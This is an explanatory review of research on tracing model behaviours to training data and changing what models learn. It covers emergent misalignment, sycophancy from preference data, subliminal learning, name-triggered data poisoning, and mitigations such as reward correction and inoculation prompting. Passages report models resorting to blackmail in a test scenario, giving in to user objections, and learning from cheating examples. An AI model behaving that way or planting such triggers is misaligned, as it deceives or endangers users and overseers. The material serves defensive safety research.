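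Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link harmful answers to insecure training code. They collected harmful answers from two models trained on insecure code and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. For the model based on Mistral, a random insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For the model based on Qwen, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These comparisons separate the two types of code, but they do not show which insecure examples contributed most to the harmful answers.

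Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, addressed that question by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, most of them on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for agreement with human values, and the researchers counted those below 3 as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose from under 5% before the fine-tuning to about 45% afterwards.

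The researchers used EK-FAC to estimate how much each example contributed, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained. They also tried WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is. Each result is an average over 12 training runs with different starting weights and data orders.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
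| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. Random removal also had almost no effect, so the changes in the other rows must depend on which examples were removed, not just how many. Removing the least influential examples makes the model worse because the remaining examples promote misalignment more strongly on average.

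Training on only the least influential 5% of examples still produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5%. When the researchers divided the data into ten groups by estimated influence and trained a model on each, misalignment generally rose with influence across the whole range. Part of the difference may be that models learn to give bad career advice less reliably from the less influential examples. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for one trained on the full dataset.

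The rankings carried over only partly to other models. Estimates for the same model trained with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a dataset of bad advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Paulo and colleagues also used rankings from Qwen and Llama models to filter the data for OLMo. This usually moved misalignment in the expected direction, but by less than OLMo's own ranking did. Rankings from the same family of models were not clearly better than others. A developer looking for the worst examples would therefore do better to compute the ranking on the model that will be trained on them.

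It remains unclear why some examples matter more. The most influential ones tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Kowal and colleagues' method starts instead from a concept, such as "evil", represented as a vector in the model's activations. They tested it on four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Filtering the data with this method and retraining changed how evil the model's answers seemed more than using ordinary influence functions did. Activation scores, which take less compute, often matched the influence functions. But separating harmful examples from harmless ones, as in these datasets, is easier than ranking 5,900 pieces of bad advice.

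### OpenAI's goblins

Rewards can also teach a model habits its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors.

The first clue came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither word was common enough to seem alarming.

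Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke them down by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A habit learned from general internet text would probably have appeared more evenly across personalities.

The Nerdy instructions to use playful language could partly explain the concentration of mentions, but not why mentions increased from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Using Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher average scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the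 datasets examined.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It also searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

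OpenAI concludes that the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and that reinforcement learning made such answers more common. Developers then reused some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which spread the pattern more widely. Each round of reuse could strengthen it.

Mentions fell sharply in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, the only intervention with a reported effect on them. The drop confirms that the setting produced many of the mentions, as the breakdown had suggested, but it is weak evidence about how the model acquired the habit, because withdrawing a setting does not retrain the model. OpenAI inferred the role of the reward from the score comparison, and inferred that the habit spread through reused answers from the parallel rise and the contents of the fine-tuning data. This account is plausible because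 the evidence is consistent and the proposed mechanism is ordinary reinforcement learning.

A direct test would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often each mentions goblins. Training further copies with and without the reused answers would test how the habit spread. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but it reports no such comparison. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned habits carry over to other contexts, researchers deliberately created a goblin habit. They told a small model to be nerdy and always mention a goblin, and kept only the answers that did so as training examples. This kind of experiment can show how a habit spreads from a known source, but not whether the same thing happened at OpenAI.

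The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, which is further evidence that the behaviour no longer depended on the instructions. Employees noticed it while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to discourage it. According to Gizmodo, users later spotted the instruction in the published code. OpenAI has since provided a command that removes the instruction.

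## Behaviour that no small set of training examples explains

A small part of OLMo 2's preference data explained much of its tendency to comply with harmful requests that had a word limit. In 2026, Rosser and Lee looked for similar causes of a wider range of behaviours in OLMo 3 and mostly failed to find them.

They started from the seven-billion-parameter model as it was before supervised fine-tuning. To limit the computation needed for retraining, they fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developer's set, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They chose seven behaviours that differed between the original and fine-tuned models: using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical theories, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing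 harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee ranked the examples for each behaviour in several ways. One method, EK-FAC, estimated influence from gradients, and another compared activations, much as Goodfire had done with OLMo 2. A third used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the activations of answers that showed the behaviour. In a fourth, the language model Gemini 3 Flash read and scored every example. Rosser and Lee then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and asked the new model 100 questions about each behaviour.

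For most behaviours, removing the highest-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random; refusal was the one clear exception. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model use the phrase less. Removing the examples that the probe ranked highest seemed to work for ethical theories, but the model retrained without them had barely become an assistant and scored low on the other behaviours too.

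Training on coding problems alone brought back many of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The habits of using bold type and validating feelings returned more weakly, and refusal did not return at all. When Rosser and Lee added the quarter of examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems, the model refused again, which is good evidence that it learns refusal from those examples.

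Rosser and Lee stripped the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type from the training data. The share of answers with bold type did not fall, even though a feature with such a clear marker should have been easy to remove.

### A control with known harmful examples

The ranking methods might have been bad at finding causes. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove.

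| Method | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Most of the methods can therefore find a cause that lies in a distinct part of the data. But the control was easy, because financial advice differs from ordinary conversation in topic as well as harmfulness.

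EK-FAC looks weak on this half-harmful dataset, although it had outperformed a harmfulness rating on the dataset of bad career advice. A method succeeds here by separating the harmful examples from the harmless ones, which a language model can do by reading them. EK-FAC instead estimates how strongly each example influences the model, and it left 1,751 harmful examples in place. The career study showed that even weak examples can do damage in such numbers. But every example in that study was harmful, so a ranking could only use differences in strength.

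EK-FAC left 13% less misalignment than random removal here, similar to the 11% in the career advice study. With about 800 answers per model, the 13% difference could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC's estimates may also have been poor, since the activation method removed fewer harmful examples but left half as much misalignment as EK-FAC did.

### Learned during fine-tuning or already present

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their main result. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint signals in nearly all the examples, so that any large subset is enough. Or the model may already have learned the behaviours as part of one or more assistant characters, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant's answers brings out the whole character.

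Rosser and Lee favour the idea of existing characters for OLMo 3. Before fine-tuning, its developer gives it an extra stage of training on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, some of it from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee also cut off answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the models from before and after fine-tuning continue them. The earlier model also showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validating feelings. Validating feelings does not fit their account well, because fine-tuning seems to have taught it, yet filtering did not remove it.

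Part of the apparent rise in each behaviour may just be a rise in how often the model answers the question. The earlier model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for their fine-tuned model and 98% for the developer's finished one.

One reader of the post also objected that the extra training stage resembles fine-tuning so closely that the boundary between them is blurred. Rosser and Lee replied that they had repeated some experiments on a model that had not gone through that stage. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. They also accepted that their results do not apply to filtering pretraining data.

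Another reader quickly tried to replicate the bold-type experiment with Claude's help. Removing bold type from the training examples reduced it in the model's answers, but only when the change covered the right examples and not just the coding ones. The reader also found bold type in 69% of the earlier model's answers, whereas Rosser and Lee had reported 29%, rising to 96% after fine-tuning. If 69% is correct, fine-tuning contributed much less to the use of bold type than it seemed. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors, and the two sets of questions may have differed.

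### Replacing answers instead of removing them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) describes an experiment that helps explain why removal fails. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts, using answers from different models. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model tended to doubt that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared with the answers that OLMo's developer had used, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference.

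The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and for 540 at least one involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with OLMo's removed the doubts about the year, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect.

When examples are deleted, the model still generalises from Gemini's other 9,000 or so answers, whereas replacing the examples shows it another way to behave. A removal test can therefore miss examples that do affect the behaviour, just as leave-one-out influence misses both of two identical records. The researchers still do not know which property of the remaining answers produces the behaviour.

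### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

The choice of models that write the answers for preference training can also have unintended effects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that all of the models tested could answer correctly. They then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3 switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

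The preference data contained no obvious examples of this. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and none of those showed a model abandoning a right answer. The accepted answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%).

But in nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. If a model C writes every accepted answer and a model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

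reward(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each model would write y. This reward favours whatever C is more likely to write than R. Giving in to objections is one such thing, even though the data never shows it, and the trained model apparently generalises that far.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The model trained on the original Qwen pair gave in 35% of the time, and 0.6% of the time when the researchers swapped the accepted and rejected answers. Swapping is not a practical remedy, because it teaches the model to imitate the weaker writer. Accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 58% with the original labels to 39% with the swapped ones, partly because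 more answers exceeded the length limit.

Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs using the activation method that had worked on OLMo 2, but this filtering did not reduce sycophancy. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen part of the data was enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset and still get an equally sycophantic model. These results cover only models with seven or eight billion parameters and one form of sycophancy.

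### Subliminal learning

A trait can even pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers was then more likely to name that animal as its favourite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

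Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to those weights. Its output on any input then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step at learning rate η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

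Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, therefore tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, and this can bring the trait along. In a student with different starting weights, the same change could have an entirely different effect.

The condition helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that shared only some parts of their history. For each teacher-student pair, they measured how likely the student was to name the teacher's animal, and compared this with the likelihood for control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

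| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models, and the last is for transfer between Pythia and OLMo. The gains exclude students that failed to beat every control, so the average effect between different models is smaller still. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, which is evidence against the view that LoRA causes the effect.

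In some models, much of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. A judge reading the sequences one by one would not have found an example that explained the transfer.

Google DeepMind had cited the different starting weights of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as evidence against subliminal learning in its own experiment. The later results weaken that argument, although transfer between different models was usually slight.

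### Data whose effects do not add up

The subject of a text also poorly predicts its effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the kind of web page that might have taught models the harmful personas behind emergent misalignment. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, to find features that became stronger in misaligned models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responded to requests for an "evil" assistant, and amplifying it made 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. Among a million web documents, those that activated such features most were often about villains, coercion and domination.

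Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, even after the researchers had cleaned them up and paired each with a suitable request. The highest rate of misaligned answers from Gemma 3 was 4.6%, in a run where about a third of its answers were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new dialogues based on the same documents. Training on those dialogues raised the rate to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Training on dialogues based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0%.

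Both the subject and the form therefore mattered. The form could have mattered because the texts were dialogues or because of GPT-4o-mini's phrasing, and testing which would require human-written dialogues on the same subjects. The documents came from a public collection that may differ from Gemma's training data, so the study does not show where Gemma learned its personas.

Adding harmless data can strengthen the effect of harmful data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these "poisoned" lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the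 time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing a number list and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the teacher's German trait. Training tends to keep a model close to its starting point, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change, because the task is a much larger part of each example than the name. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the trait when a prompt contains the name is

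L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. This is consistent with the experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German. The formula does not explain why a Gemma model learned the trait from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

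The effect also occurred without a teacher's hidden signals. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, under a prompt to care only about passing. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When honest answers under an ordinary prompt replaced four fifths of the examples, the figure rose to 15.7%. An auditor who tested only the cheating examples would have underestimated the misalignment.

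Poisoned lists alone produced no German, and neither did clean lists alone, but together they produced it 72% of the time. Methods that give each example a fixed score and add up the scores cannot represent this interaction. The experiments used small models and data that the researchers constructed, so it is unknown how often such interactions occur in ordinary training.

### Reinforcement learning

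In reinforcement learning, the model writes its training data during training. Removing one early answer changes the model slightly, so it writes different answers from then on. An investigator therefore cannot remove an answer and keep the rest of the data the same.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, built a set of tests called BehaviorTrace to check whether gradient methods work in this setting. To plant a cause, Nautiyal first used ten supervised examples to teach a small Qwen model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, a random half of the answers could earn a large bonus for containing QZXBT. The attribution methods had to find the answers that earned it. In an earlier, similar experiment, leaving out such answers weakened the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out random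 ones changed nothing.

The methods seemed to succeed at first. About 40% of the answers they ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking answers by the size of the gradient alone, with no information about the habit, did better in two of the three training runs. The training algorithm explains why. It writes four answers to each prompt and weights each one by its advantage:

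advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all four answers earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the gradient. The bonus makes the rewards differ, so steps in which an answer received it tend to have larger gradients. The methods had identified the steps in which the model was learning, but within those steps they were no better than random at picking out the responsible answers. They could not have done much better, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient.

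Nautiyal next calculated a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers because the training logs had not kept the text. By this stage the model wrote QZXBT so often that answers without it were improbable, and ranking answers by their probability worked at least as well as the gradient methods. After a correction for this, the main gradient method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. On a new sample of answers from the second run's model, it scored 0.53. A researcher with only one run and one sample could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

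Gradients for the QZXBT tokens alone were more consistent, and pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. The many other tokens in a whole answer obscure this signal in its gradient, so scoring short stretches of text may work better. This approach has not been tested on a behaviour such as sycophancy, which can spread across a whole answer.

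## Changing what a model learns from its data

Most of the investigations so far began with a trained model's behaviour and looked for its cause. A developer who still has the data can also forecast what a model will learn from it, then change the data or the training before the behaviour appears.

### Forecasts from preference data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) make such forecasts in *Anatomy of Post-Training* by running preference data through a model that has not yet trained on it. Their main tests used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's activations, then group features that tend to be active together. One group might respond to refusals and another to web links. If a group is more active in accepted answers than in rejected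 ones, training will probably strengthen whatever it responds to.

Accepted answers may simply be longer, which would make many features more common in them. To correct for this, the researchers sort the pairs into clusters by the content of their answers and calculate

forecast = (average difference inside the cluster) − (average difference outside it)

For each feature and pair, the difference is 1 if the feature appears only in the accepted answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 30% of pairs about sensitive topics only the accepted answer contains a link, and in 5% only the rejected one does. The average difference is then 0.25. If the average is 0.04 in the rest of the data, the forecast is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, and training should teach the model to add links when it discusses sensitive topics.

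Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method forecasts how answers to a given type of prompt will change. Its R² was only 0.58, partly because many types of prompt made up about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

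The fit of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the same autoencoder measured both the forecast and the outcome. A good fit therefore does not guarantee that a group's description in words is right, or that the model will change the same way on other requests.

Tests of the model's behaviour confirmed several of the forecasts. After DPO, the model complied with more harmful requests. In many of the pairs responsible, the request was framed as fiction, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. The model also gave more web links on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, adds that the model began to praise users for profound-sounding nonsense about physics. General tests of sycophancy had shown almost no change, so a developer relying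 on them would have missed this.

The method may still miss behaviours that do not appear in the answers, such as the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to the same data. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into Silico, a platform it markets to developers.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an earlier way to make the same kind of forecast. The method starts with a verbal description of a trait, such as "sycophantic", and collects answers that show the trait and answers that do not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the vector as the difference between the average activations of the two groups, much like Goodfire's behaviour vector for OLMo 2. A developer can then measure how far a dataset's answers lie along this vector, compared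 with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers lie further towards sycophancy, training on them should make the model more sycophantic. Kowal and colleagues' activation score has the same form.

A persona vector takes much less work than an autoencoder, but the developer has to think of the trait first, and few developers would have thought to make a vector for stories about dying fish.

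### Correcting the reward

A developer who dislikes a forecast can remove examples or, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2, swap their labels. Several other methods keep the examples and change what the model learns from them.

| Method | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing examples | Which examples the model trains on | Loses useful content; the remaining examples may teach the same thing |
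| Masking tokens | Which words in an example the model learns from | Needs a score for every token; weak on traits spread over a whole answer |
| Correcting the reward | How strongly training favours an answer | Needs a reliable detector for the trait; strong corrections lower accuracy |
| Steering | The model's activations during training | Can alter other behaviour, such as refusals |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompts, which ask for the unwanted trait during training | Sensitive to wording; some prompts can still bring out the trait |

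Bhalla and colleagues treat these methods as different ways of doing the same thing. Preference training usually rewards good answers while holding the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is proportional to

p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where p is the probability before training, r is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model back. If part of the reward comes from an unwanted trait, the developer can subtract a score s for that trait:

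corrected reward = r − λs

Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and identical except that one contains an invented link, which adds 1 to its reward. With β = 1, training makes that answer e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. If s is 1 for the link, a correction with λ = 1 makes the two equally likely again. With λ = 2, the answer without the link becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the one with it, so the correction can reverse the learned preference as well as cancel it.

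This helped repair the weakened refusals. Bhalla and colleagues tried several methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only correcting the reward fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

The researchers also planted five traits, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins like the one OpenAI had found. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and added preference pairs that favoured the trait for 5% of the preference prompts. This was enough to make the model mention goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests. Correcting the reward, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the planted traits substantially. Masking tokens worked less well on diffuse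 traits such as formality, which don't depend on particular words. Because the researchers made the vector for each trait from separate examples that showed it, the results are good evidence that a developer can suppress a known trait, but weaker evidence that the method would have discovered an unknown one. Goodfire reports, however, that its forecasts picked out the goblins.

The problems that arose naturally were harder to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts: invented links, flattery about physics, the unwelcome fan fiction, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. The best method for each reduced the behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links, which were still more common than before DPO. Deleting the fan-fiction pairs did not stop the model from becoming more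 willing to write such stories. The researchers later found a much larger cluster of fan fiction in the supervised fine-tuning data, so DPO may have amplified something the model had already learned.

The theory assumes that the reward is a sum of contributions from independent traits. To test what happens when traits are related, the researchers targeted one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold type, tables or emoji. Most methods reduced the other kinds too. Scores based on single autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the targeted formatting. A developer trying to reduce flattery could similarly make a model less polite.

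### Steering during training

Steering adds a persona vector for a trait, such as sycophancy, to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models fine-tuned on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, the models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait they were taught. The strongest steering lowered sycophancy scores to between 28% and 76%, but hallucination scores only to between 70% and 95%.

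Steering against hallucination had a larger effect on refusals. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 61% to 22% for Llama, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% for two Qwen models. The hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may only have counteracted that. Steering against sycophancy raised the success rate for Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so that small rise may be due to chance. The models' scores on general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both effects.

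Training can also counteract the steering. When Bhalla and colleagues steered accepted answers towards refusal, the trained model became less responsive to the refusal vector. They got better results by steering the rejected answers instead, so that the vector accounted for the refusals that the data trained the model to avoid.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. The method needs no access to activations or rewards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model almost never used Spanish once the instruction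 was removed, but it still often used capitals.

A likely reason is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. A training step pushes up the score of the next token in a training answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, for example, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Training with the instruction therefore does little to make a model that normally answers in English use Spanish in general.

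One experiment supports this account. The researchers first trained a Qwen model to answer in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. Their wording had not changed, so their effect depended on whether they made the model more likely to show the trait.

The technique also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and on odd but harmless tastes in art and music. All three caused misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in each case, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Irrelevant instructions did not help. Similarly, earlier models trained on insecure code that a user had requested for teaching may have avoided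 misalignment because the request already accounted for the flaws.

However, some prompts may still bring out the trait. Telling the inoculated model "You write insecure code" could restore the broad misalignment, even though this instruction had not appeared in training and did not ask for anything malicious. An auditor who tested only with ordinary prompts would miss this.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest choosing the instruction by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, and using the strongest. In four settings, this measure correlated with the success of the inoculation at 0.57 to 0.90. It did not help with a Qwen model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, because no candidate brought out the behaviour. Safer models can present the same problem. *Inoculation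 Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts failed to produce bad advice or misalignment, possibly because the models refused. Asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

Small changes in wording can make an instruction much less effective. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to agree with users' solutions to arithmetic problems. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was an effective inoculation, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much weaker. Adding the instructions to data without the unwanted behaviour did not significantly reduce performance on the tasks, although in one case the model became worse at following instructions. A developer can therefore use the method without knowing exactly which examples are bad.

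### Documents or tokens

Removing whole examples is imprecise when only a few words in each one are harmful. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) showed this in the toxic-language experiment that Matlin and colleagues cite. The researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their influence on toxic output, removed the highest-ranked and retrained. Removing a tenth of the documents had little effect. Removing half reduced toxicity by only 33% and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, by 21%.

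One problem was that the most influential documents were often full of common words and punctuation, which help a model to write anything. The researchers therefore subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. They selected high-scoring tokens, along with their immediate neighbours, up to a limit of 2% of the data. Then they changed the quantity that training minimises to

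−(sum of ln p over ordinary tokens) + (sum of ln p over selected tokens)

so that the model learned to predict the ordinary tokens and to avoid the selected ones.

In the toxicity test, each model completed thousands of prompts, 25 times each. Across four models, the new method cut the average score of the most toxic completion to roughly a fifth to a quarter of its original value. It cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. For a model with a billion parameters, that share fell from 59% to 6.5%. Replacing the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered it only to 36%.

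Besides switching to tokens, Coalson and colleagues improved the influence score and penalised the selected tokens instead of merely leaving them out, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the switch. The method also raised the billion-parameter model's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2 and lowered its accuracy on a reading test from 51% to 46%. Applying the method to a model that had already finished pretraining harmed fluency much less and still reduced the toxicity scores by a factor of three to five.

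Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, used a simpler intervention to study emergent misalignment. They took 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and a model that had already trained on such advice, and scored each token by how much more probable the training had made it:

score = ln p(after training) − ln p(before training)

They then trained new, smaller models on the same text but masked the 40% of answer tokens with the highest scores. The models still read the masked tokens as context, but their errors on those tokens did not count toward the training loss.

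| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

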